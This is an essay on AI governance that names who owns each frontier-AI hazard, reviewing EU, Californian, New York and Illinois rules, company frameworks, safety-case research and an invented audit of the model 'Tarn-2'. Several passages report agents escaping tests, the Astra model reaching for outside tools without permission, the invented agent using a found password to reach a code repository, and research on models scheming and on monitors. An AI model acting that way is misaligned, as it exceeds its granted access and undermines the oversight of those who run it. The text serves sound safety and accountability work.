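Most AI law puts duties on the developer and lets it decide which of its people will carry them out. California's complaint against OpenAI likewise names companies and no individual. A European code of practice goes further by describing which posts and committees should hold particular responsibilities. New York will require the names of three people, but only so that officials know whom to contact. None of these rules appears to require a named owner for each hazard.

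### The European code's four responsibilities

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that come from those models' advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

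In Commitment 8 of that chapter, signatories promise to define who manages systemic risk at every level of the company. The code divides the work into four responsibilities and describes an arrangement for each. A company that adopts all four arrangements is presumed to comply, though it may choose others.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement presumed to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
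| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the process and checking it, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run that work |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | Somebody such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

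One reason to give ownership to the executives whose work creates the risk is that a head of product can delay a launch, change the product and pay for a control, which a safety officer often can't. But she also usually wants to launch, and the code assigns the monitoring to a different executive because of this conflict of interest. Under the code, boards also oversee whether everyone with a responsibility has enough staff, money, information and computing power. An owner with these resources has much of what Alan Frew lacked at the parcel depot.

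Under the code, executives pass lower-level duties to managers who each run a research area or a product, so the code's owners are not quite hazard owners. If the hazard is that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, one manager may be responsible for the training data, a second for the chatbot, and a third for the version that other companies build into their own products. The company could match the code's description without anyone below the executives following biological misuse from start to finish.

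The code also does not specify who the risk acceptor is. Commitment 4 requires a company to set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them with a safety margin to each systemic risk and to all of them together, and go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If the chief risk officer thinks a model's refusals are too easy to bypass, she can put that in the assessment and take it to the board committee, but nothing in Commitment 8 gives her a veto, so whether the launch goes ahead depends on the company's own rules.

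### What Brussels receives, and what companies must keep

The safety framework must describe how the company has allocated these responsibilities. The company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving the framework. The AI Office also receives a report on each model by its release, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees that the company is acting in good faith. The public may get only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

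The rules on records are stricter for technical documents than for decisions. Companies must keep descriptions of a model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. They must also keep track of "key decisions" about risk, but the European Commission's text sets no separate retention period for these, and a company may wait until the AI Office asks before gathering them from different places. By then somebody may have deleted the message in which an executive approved the release. A dated entry in a hazard log would avoid that problem.

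One of the chapter's recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warns that information leading up to an incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten before the company learns what has happened. The items in an incident report nevertheless focus on the model. They include the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed, but no separate item covers the people who made the decisions. A company could describe in detail how agents escaped from a test without identifying who approved the test.

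Developers can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written as if by an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the European code and has a section on defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. A developer that adapts it will still need to add owners for particular hazards and controls.

### California: a duty to describe governance

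Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier AI. The laws' main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but it does not have to name a person, a post or a board committee. Before releasing a model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

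A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which gives developers a reason to write vaguely. If a framework promises that the head of safety will approve every release, the company breaks the law when somebody else approves one. A promise of "appropriate review" is much harder to break. The fine is too small to be the main reason for vague wording, since $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers. But lawyers check these documents before publication and are likely to prefer the vaguer wording anyway.

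California's whistleblower protections may do more to establish who knew about a danger. Large developers must give staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. Directors who receive this information will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told.

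The same protections may lead companies to list their responsible staff. The protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must tell these employees about their rights, either by displaying notices at work or by sending a written notice each year that every one of them acknowledges. A company that chooses written notices has to work out who these employees are. The resulting list would not match names to hazards, but an auditor could compare it with the hazard log and ask about anyone who appears in only one of them.

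Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. They must explain what kind of redactions they made, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

### New York: three names for the regulator

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's law, including the framework, the wording on governance practices and the five-year rule for redacted text. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum fine will be $3 million for violations after the first.

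The main addition is a disclosure statement, which a large developer must file before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the company must identify itself, its larger owners if it is privately held, and a first, second and third contact, with their names and contact information. It must file again every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The regulator will publish a list of the companies that have filed but must leave out the contacts' details.

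These contacts are responsible for receiving official enquiries, so a company could name three lawyers who know nothing about its hazard log. But the rule could prevent the kind of delay that followed when OpenAI wrote to a general address about the Medicare portal. A New York official with an urgent question will have a named contact and two substitutes. Because the company must correct the filing when the details change, the official should also be less likely to call someone who has left the company.

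Under the Act, a developer can still claim that another person, organisation or factor was responsible for a harm. That is reasonable, because an outside tester or a customer may have caused it, but it makes the developer's contracts with testers and customers more important.

### Illinois: an outside auditor

Illinois passed the third law in 2026. The law firm Skadden, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describes it as the only one of the three to require an independent audit. Some duties begin on 1 January 2027 and those on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance and assess its internal controls.

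The auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practice. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published (Wilson Sonsini). The report describes whether the developer complied and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). As in the other two states, developers must keep the information they redact for five years (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

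A determined auditor could use these powers to ask who owned a particular hazard on a given date and to request the record in which somebody accepted the remaining risk. If nobody could answer, she could report a weakness in the company's internal controls. But the legal standard is the statute and the company's own framework, so an auditor who takes a narrower view could confirm only that the company had kept a vague promise.

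The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The ban on financial interests rules out ties such as shareholdings, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems too, and it signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. Outsiders will learn very little from the public summary about whether the auditor read the evidence. To find out, a state official would have to ask to see the working papers, if the law allows it.

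All three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. In the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, which became the state's law, the definition covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also result from one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Fatal medical advice given to one user at a time would fall outside the definition, so a company could meet its duties on catastrophic risk in all three states without making anyone responsible for that hazard.

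### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

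As reported, the accord would create a body inside each company to supervise risk and have an outside firm carry out checks. These roles roughly correspond to oversight and assurance in the European code. The accord would leave each company to assign the code's other two responsibilities, managing the risk and monitoring that work from day to day.

| Rules | Who must be identified | To whom | Records |
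|---|---|---|---|
| European code, voluntary | Posts and bodies with each of the four responsibilities | The AI Office | Ten years for technical documents and five for incidents; no stated period for key decisions |
| California | The company, with a description of its governance | The public | Redacted text kept in full for five years |
| New York, from 2027 | The company, its larger owners and three named contacts | The state regulator, which does not publish the contacts | As in California |
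| Illinois, audits from 2028 | The company, which must also hire an independent auditor | The public; the auditor can see unredacted material | Redacted text kept in full for five years; rules on keeping audit results |
| White House accord, voluntary | A board committee and an external auditor | Not reported | Not reported |

### OpenAI: two companies and one chief executive

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's framework under California's law and its public summary under the European code. The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

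A regulator can learn from this which company to contact, but not who manages any particular danger. The published text clearly assigns only one of the European code's four responsibilities, oversight. It is also unclear how much an Irish board could do about a model trained in California. If the board can block a European release, it has real authority over that release, but if it only receives reports, it would fail the tests of a real owner, although overseers need less direct control than owners.

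The framework is more specific about who may change it. Those who can propose updates include the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. Material changes go to the Irish board and to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Being able to propose an update does not give an executive a duty to manage a hazard, but the list does show which posts OpenAI considers relevant.

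OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's residual risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. This is good practice, and similar to the conditions Stuart Lomas set for reopening the entry on Belt 4. But the passage on approval states only that a model "may be approved", not who approves it. The framework refers readers to another document, the company's Preparedness Framework, for that information.

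Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board's safety and security committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI therefore has a risk acceptor with clear authority, but outsiders can't tell who accepted the risk of a particular release, because the chief executive may have delegated the decision. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach, so these roles may change.

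These rules mainly cover the decision to release a model, not decisions like the restart of cyber tests on 7 July. A chief executive can't approve every test, so a company also needs to name the people who can start and stop them.

OpenAI lists manipulation among its four systemic risks but describes its approach as exploratory. It publishes capability levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, so whoever accepts this risk has no published threshold to apply. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand, because influence campaigns depend on how people use the model. That may be right, but it makes the monitoring team the most important control owner.

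### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has a post for this purpose, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its May 2025 policy, the officer and the chief executive both had to agree that a model's safeguards were good enough to go ahead, so the officer could in effect block a release. Before acting, they told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The strength of the officer's power depends on who can remove the officer and on what grounds.

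In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. This is a rare case of a developer publicly naming the person who manages catastrophic risk. Kaplan understands the technology and has the seniority to be heard. However, under the European code, the executive who monitors risk should have no responsibility for research. Someone who holds both posts fits the code's description of an owner better than that of a monitor, so somebody else needs to do the monitoring.

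Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with a version built around Risk Reports and plans it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps. It also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Without a fixed rule for stopping, more depends on who judges the risk acceptable, so each Risk Report should identify who approved it, when, and over what objections.

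The other three companies gave less detail in their 2025 documents. Google DeepMind relied on internal councils to approve its response when a model reached a dangerous level of capability. Meta referred to senior decision-makers without giving their posts. xAI came closest to having hazard owners, because it proposed a risk owner for each main area, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. But it named nobody, and its proposal does not show that anyone holds these posts.

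These documents change often, so the table gives the version used for each company. Anyone assessing a company now should check whether its latest version still includes the roles.

| Developer and version | Who is named | For which risks | Who may accept residual risk | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Chief executive, Safety Advisory Group, board committee; two legal entities | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, self-improving AI; the 2026 document adds manipulation and other loss of control | Chief executive or designee | The advisory group, by recommendation; the board, which can reverse a decision; staff, through a policy on raising concerns |
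| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Weapons of mass destruction; AI that does AI research | The two together | Either of the two; staff, anonymously, with a route to the board for complaints about the officer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Several company councils | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, AI research, deceptive models | The appropriate council | The councils, by withholding approval |
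| Meta, February 2025 | "Senior decision-makers" | Cyber attacks; chemical and biological weapons | A leadership team | Reviewers, before the decision |
| xAI, 2025 | A risk owner for each area, without names | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control | Not specified | Staff, who can take urgent dangers to government agencies |

OpenAI and Anthropic were clear about who accepts the risk but did not give each danger an owner. xAI did the reverse. A company that did both would have most of a workable system, but it would still need to assign responsibility for each safeguard. None of the five frameworks names the person who maintains a particular safeguard, such as the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents.

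### What a company may have but not publish

A company may have assigned owners to its hazards even if its public framework doesn't list them. OpenAI calls its published text a summary of a fuller framework and refers to two internal incident-response plans, which may well assign tasks to particular positions. The AI Office can read more than the public, and may already know who holds the responsibilities that the summary leaves out.

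Public documents can also make a company look better organised than it is. A framework may describe a post that has been vacant for months, or a committee that approves everything put before it.

Evidence from one real decision would be more useful than another page of policy. An auditor could choose a recent release and ask for the assessment, the dated approval, the name of the approver and any written objection. A company with a good system could produce these in a day. Needing three weeks and several meetings to work out who approved the release would suggest that responsibility was unclear in practice, even if the company's written framework assigns it.

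### The case for keeping names private

Attackers have reason to bribe, blackmail or deceive anyone who can switch off a safeguard or approve access to a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copied them would have the model. A published list of control owners would show attackers whom to approach. The European Commission's code counts disgruntled employees, infiltrators and even senior managers among the "insider threats" that developers must guard against. OpenAI uses approval by several people as one of its protections for unreleased weights, so an attacker may have to compromise more than one person.

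Harassment is a second concern. If a company publicly named the owner of "harm to children", that person could receive abuse whenever the company's chatbot behaved badly, even after spending months asking for a better filter. Capable people might refuse the job, and it would then probably go to somebody who cared less about the danger or did not understand the role.

Names also go out of date quickly. Under the European code, every change to a framework needs a version number, an explanation and a new notification to the AI Office. If the framework named forty hazard owners, the company would have to issue a new version each time one of them resigned. The names belong in a separate schedule that the company can update without changing the framework.

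These arguments are much stronger for ordinary staff than for the people at the top. The head of OpenAI is already well known, so publishing that he accepts residual risk exposes him to little that he doesn't already face. British regulators list banks' senior managers in a public register, including some who control very large sums of money. It seems reasonable to publish the name of whoever approves a release but withhold the names of the engineers who maintain the filters.

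### The case for giving names to regulators and auditors

Regulators and auditors can do things with names that they can't do with job titles. They can check that the owner of a hazard is not also accepting its risk. They can see that one manager owns forty hazards, or that the holder of a post has changed three times in a year. They can interview the owner instead of a spokesperson chosen by the company, then ask her in six months whether she got the budget she requested. After an incident, they know whose records to preserve first.

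New York's rule on contacts shows that a law can require names without publishing them. The rule could be extended to hazard owners fairly easily, but it would need stronger confidentiality protections. The New York State Legislature exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public-records law, but the section on contacts only keeps their details off the published list. A law that collected the names of people with access to dangerous models should explicitly exempt those names from public-records requests.

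In Illinois, the auditor could inspect the names at the developer's offices, so there would be no second copy to steal. But the company could then alter the list after an accident. To make such changes detectable, the company could compute a digital fingerprint of the list each month and send only that to the regulator. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would change if anyone edited even one name, and it reveals nothing useful about the list if the company adds some random text before computing it. An investigator could later recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the list was the one in force at the time.

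A regulator also needs enough staff to use the list of hazard owners. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the experts who led the drafting of the European chapter supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They worried that its existing staff were few and constantly facing urgent deadlines. If nobody at the regulator has time to call the hazard owners, the list will only be useful after an accident.

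## Assigning owners in a frontier AI safety case: a worked example

A safety framework may specify who approves a model. But the safety case behind that approval contains many claims, each of which depends on tests and assumptions, and somebody has to notice when these go out of date.

### How the published templates work

Clymer and colleagues gave developers an early method for making a safety case in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The developer describes the model and its setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and argues that they are unlikely. The arguments come in four kinds: the model is incapable of causing these outcomes, outside controls would prevent them, the model would not try to cause them, or trustworthy AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

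In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. They did not extend this duty to other firms that build products on the model. The AI Security Institute's later templates each cover a single danger, such as a model helping with hacking. Hilton and colleagues (2025) listed unsolved problems, including which overall claim a case should try to prove.

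The two definitions from 2024, both quoted by Feakins and colleagues, describe an argument about a system but don't mention anyone who must keep that argument true. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments, has the same gap. Its core symbols stand for goals, strategies, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications, so a developer can draw the whole diagram correctly without naming an owner for any hazard, assumption or test. For example, a piece of evidence refers to data or results, which lets a reader find the March biology test but not the person who must repeat it in June.

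Assumptions are the easiest to neglect. In one safety case template for hacking, Feakins and colleagues found that the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" was supported directly by evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The missing step would be an assumption something like "the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would". That could become false overnight if somebody publishes a better tool for steering the model. An owner would watch for such tools and order a new test when one appeared.

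### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues complain that this work starts too late, with tests on a finished model. Their complaint is part of a larger argument about borrowing safety cases from other industries. The founding papers recommend safety cases because industries such as nuclear power and aviation use them, but that is a good reason only if developers adopt those industries' methods along with the name. If a developer leaves out hazard analysis, early design decisions and the years after release, the older industries' record is no evidence that its safety case will work.

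The charge fits Clymer and colleagues best, because they chose to focus on deployment decisions and a limited "deployment window". It fits Buhl and colleagues less well, since their wording covers development and they briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. Hilton and colleagues would allow a separate case for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Feakins and colleagues object that this hides how choices at one stage affect the next. A separate case helps with ownership because the head of pretraining can honestly sign it, but somebody else must then own the connections between the cases.

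The paper's sample argument covers two hazards: weapons knowledge, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each, it describes controls during development, at release and afterwards, so there is work to assign long before the launch decision.

Feakins and colleagues are less critical about hazard logs. They think developers are well placed to keep these logs because developers already publish test results, safety blog posts and system cards. These publications do provide raw material for a log, but a system card describes a model at one date, and publishing a test result doesn't commit anybody to fixing the problems found.

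On residual risk, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on training models not to scheme (covertly pursue other goals). The method cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Someone must decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and the percentage alone isn't enough to decide that. An agent that schemed in 1% of 10,000 real tasks would do so 100 times, but tests designed to provoke scheming are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary work.

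They also raise a problem with multiplying likelihood by severity. The severity of ending civilisation seems infinite, so the risk seems infinite too, even if a model has only a negligible chance of causing it. They think ALARP eases this, because a risk owner may stop when the cost of more precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so nobody could ever release a model. The risk acceptor needs a ceiling on the probability of such a disaster, set before the results come in.

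### Whether the hazards are too hard to define

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, replies that it is unclear how to apply safety engineering methods to advanced AI, or whether they work. Long writes from within the field, as a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, where Feakins also works. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If it is too narrow, the argument leaves out some risks, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for risks they cannot control. They then state the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually consider only its intended use.

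Each step is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model. The boundary could include only the model, or also the tools it uses or the software customers connect to it. Nobody can list the model's operating conditions, and someone seeking help making a nerve agent is not an intended user. Feakins and colleagues accept that it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. Long argues that more diligent paperwork would not solve these difficulties, because they are scientific problems about how intelligent agents work.

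This limits what an owner can claim, but a badly defined hazard needs an owner even more than a familiar one does, because somebody has to keep revising its description. Long's point about boundaries also gives a way to check the choice of owner. If the proposed owner controls nothing inside the boundary, either the boundary is wrong or someone else should own the hazard.

### What OpenAI asks for before training

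OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face.

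The case has to cover the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), its containment and the monitoring of what it does. The journalist Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review that follows:

1. Somebody from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must reply.
2. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
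3. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, staff carry out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The senior leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance appraisals take this into account. Internal oversight bodies such as the safety and security committee can read the case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. OpenAI also wants developers to store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

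This is an advance in naming who is responsible for training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development, but only for models that reached its highest capability threshold. The dissent report may be the best part, because it gives a named person the job of disagreeing. The appraisals could work badly, since a leader whose bonus depends on having few incidents has a reason to leave some unrecorded.

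The three vetoes may be less independent than they look. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems, reporting to her (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026)). If Glaese and Jain each held a veto, Jain might have to block a run that her manager wanted. OpenAI made the change so that safety staff would have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, which is also valuable.

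The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would give the board and technical staff vetoes too, so that the power is not limited to one level of management. More vetoes would help if the holders worked independently, but each might assume that somebody else would object. Mowshowitz doubts that all of OpenAI's measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

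The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, the stage Clymer and colleagues concentrated on. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before release. Those decisions "may be reviewed" with the company's advisory group, so it is still unclear from the published text who signs at each stage.

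OpenAI's proposal makes leaders answerable for a whole run, much as the Ministry of Defence makes one person answerable for a whole project. The company still needs a hazard register that assigns responsibility below that level.

### An invented register for Tarn-2

The company, model, people and figures in this example are invented. Harbottle AI is about to train Tarn-2, a general-purpose model that can write software and work as an agent. It plans to start reinforcement learning on 1 March 2027 and release the model on 1 July. The register lists posts, and a separate schedule records who holds each post and since when.

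| Hazard | Hazard owner | Risk acceptor | Main evidence | First acceptance expires | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-01: a user gets expert help to make a biological or chemical weapon | Director of misuse safeguards | Chief executive | Specialists' attempts to get past the refusals, on the version for release | 30 September | A bypass that works on most questions, or a new way to use the model |
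| T-02: during training, an agent uses an account, network or service outside its task | Director of reinforcement learning | Chief technology officer, unless the head of safety vetoes | Tests with planted passwords, and attempts to escape the sandbox | 15 March | Any attempt, successful or not, or a poor result in the password test |
| T-03: an outside evaluator runs a test on a network that is connected to real systems | Head of external testing | Chief technology officer, unless the head of safety vetoes | An isolation check on the day of the test | 9 April, when the test ends | A change to the network, the model or its safeguards |
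| T-04: a hazard that is missing from this register | Chief operating officer, as default owner | Chief executive, for the adequacy of the search only | Dated records of two separate searches | 30 May | The first report of a new hazard, or the start of a new stage |

**T-01** has one owner across the training data, the chatbot and the version that other companies build on, so that their managers do not each leave it to the others.

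**T-02** resembles a problem that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it decided not to release. In a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Jain said the model would push ahead without asking permission and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Harbottle's acceptance lasts only 14 days because training keeps changing the model, so test results from an old copy soon stop describing the current one. Attempts count as incidents even if a barrier stopped them. Mowshowitz wants developers to adopt this rule, and he is right, because the next barrier may be weaker.

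The owner of **T-03** is at Harbottle, because Harbottle decides whether to hand over the model, but the evaluator owns the controls on its own network.

**T-04** partly answers another of Mowshowitz's worries, about safety cases that list risks one by one. The chief executive can accept that the search for hazards was good enough for 90 days, since he cannot sensibly accept a danger that nobody has described. If the search turns out to have missed something, the chief operating officer can switch the model off.

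The searchers can start by comparing other companies' lists with their own. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* uses the differences between companies' frameworks to study how they prioritize risks. If OpenAI lists manipulation and Harbottle doesn't, the owner of the search should be able to explain why.

### The audit: 7 controls out of 12

An auditor checks the register on 8 February, three weeks before training starts. A control passes if somebody has accepted responsibility for it in writing and can stop the run at any hour, alone or by calling a colleague on duty. "Run" here includes an outside test and the live service.

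| Control | Hazard | Owner | Power to stop the run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove weapons material from the training data | T-01 | Head of training data | Yes | Pass |
| 2. Train the model to refuse | T-01 | Head of refusal training | Yes | Pass |
| 3. Filter requests and answers | T-01 | Head of live safeguards | Yes | Pass |
| 4. Cut the sandbox off from the internet | T-02 | Head of research infrastructure | Yes | Pass |
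| 5. Watch the agents and raise alerts | T-02 | On-call monitoring lead | No | Fail |
| 6. Pause the run if nobody answers an alert | T-02 | None | None | Fail |
| 7. Agree which safeguards are off and what the agent may reach | T-03 | External testing manager | Yes | Pass |
| 8. Check the isolation before the test | T-03 | None | None | Fail |
| 9. Watch the test | T-03 | Evaluator's duty engineer | No | Fail |
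| 10. Search for new hazards before each stage | T-04 | Head of risk review | Yes | Pass |
| 11. Receive reports from staff, users and outsiders | T-04 | Incident desk manager | Yes | Pass |
| 12. Withdraw the model and restore an earlier one | T-04 | None | None | Fail |

Of the 12 controls, three have no owner and two have an owner who cannot stop the run. The remaining seven, or 58%, have an owner who can. If the auditor had checked only for names, she would have reported nine out of 12, or 75%.

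The total also doesn't show which hazards have the failed controls. All three controls on weapons pass, but only one in three passes for each of the two agent hazards. Harbottle could raise its score to 67% by adding three well-owned controls to T-01, without fixing any of the controls on the agent hazards. The score should therefore have no pass mark. A failed control should block whatever activity it protects, so controls 5 and 6 block training, while 8 and 9 block the outside test. Control 12 blocks both, because withdrawing the model is the last resort for every hazard.

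A pass means only that somebody with authority is looking after the control. The filter in control 3 may have an excellent owner and still miss half the dangerous requests, so the auditor has to read the test results to find out how well it works.

### Repairing the five gaps

Under Control 5, which covers the alerts, the monitoring lead could see an agent misbehaving but had to wake a research director to stop it. Harbottle now gives whoever is on call a button that pauses the run, and requires the chief technology officer's approval to restart it. It also promises in writing not to penalise anyone for an honest mistake. If idle computers cost £40,000 an hour and a mistaken pause lasts two hours, each mistake costs £80,000, so the company would break even if it made 20 of them to avoid one £1.6 million incident.

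**Control 6, the automatic pause,** should pause the run if nobody responds to an alert within 30 minutes. The platform team wrote the software and the security team wrote the alert rules, but each thought the other had tested the result. The head of the training platform accepts ownership of the control and runs a drill, sending a false alert at 3 a.m. that everybody ignores. The run takes 52 minutes to pause because the alert sits in a queue for 22 minutes before the clock starts. She changes the clock to start when the alert enters the queue, and in the second drill the run pauses after 30 minutes.

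**Control 8** is the isolation check. The contract stated that "the parties shall ensure appropriate isolation", without making any one person responsible. A new clause assigns the check to the evaluator's infrastructure lead. On the morning of the test he must try to reach several outside addresses from inside the test network and send Harbottle the results. Harbottle switches on access to the model only after it has read them.

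**Control 9** covers watching the test. Previously, the evaluator's duty engineer had to email Harbottle to end a test. She and Harbottle's on-call lead now each have a key that cuts off the model immediately.

**Control 12, withdrawing the model.** The head of live operations owns this control and practises restoring the previous model. During the drill, she finds that an early copy of Tarn-2 had already graded the answers used to train a smaller model, so withdrawing Tarn-2 would not remove its influence. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing data or grading, so that they can undo the effects. Harbottle starts a list of such uses and gives the head of live operations the authority to stop them.

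By 26 February, 11 of the 12 controls pass. The evaluator's lawyers have not approved the new clause, so control 8 still has no owner. Training starts on time, but the outside test is delayed.

### Tracing the decision to restart

In October, another auditor asks why Harbottle restarted training Tarn-2 on 11 March. She opens T-02 and finds the approval, signed by Tobias Renner, the chief technology officer, with links to the supporting records.

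At 02:10 on 9 March, an agent assigned to repair software found a password in a file and used it to try to log in to the company's code repository. Hanne Solberg, the monitoring lead on duty, paused the run at 02:31. The agent's own record is in storage that nobody can edit, so the auditor can check this account of the incident against it.

The training team searched all 212,000 training tasks, removed that password and 17 others, and asked to restart. Iwan Pritchard, from another team, wrote the dissent report. He argued that the agent was still just as likely to use a password if it found one. The team responded by planting a fake password in 500 tasks. The agent used it in 6 of them, or 1.2%.

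Colette Marsh, the head of safety, did not use her veto and recorded her reason, which was that the sandbox had no route to the internet. Renner then accepted the risk until 25 March, on condition that the team repeated the test weekly and reopened the decision if the rate passed 2%.

The auditor can now disagree with him on the evidence he had when he signed. Six cases in 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.6%, so the model may already have been over the limit by then. He could have asked for 2,000 tasks instead of 500. She can also see that on 18 March, after he signed, the model used the password in 14 tasks out of 500, or 2.8%, and the on-call lead stopped the run that afternoon.

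An outsider at a real company may find this much harder. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Apollo's team will spend four months testing four claims, including one about whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards (Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Each claim ought to have an owner at OpenAI whom Apollo can question.

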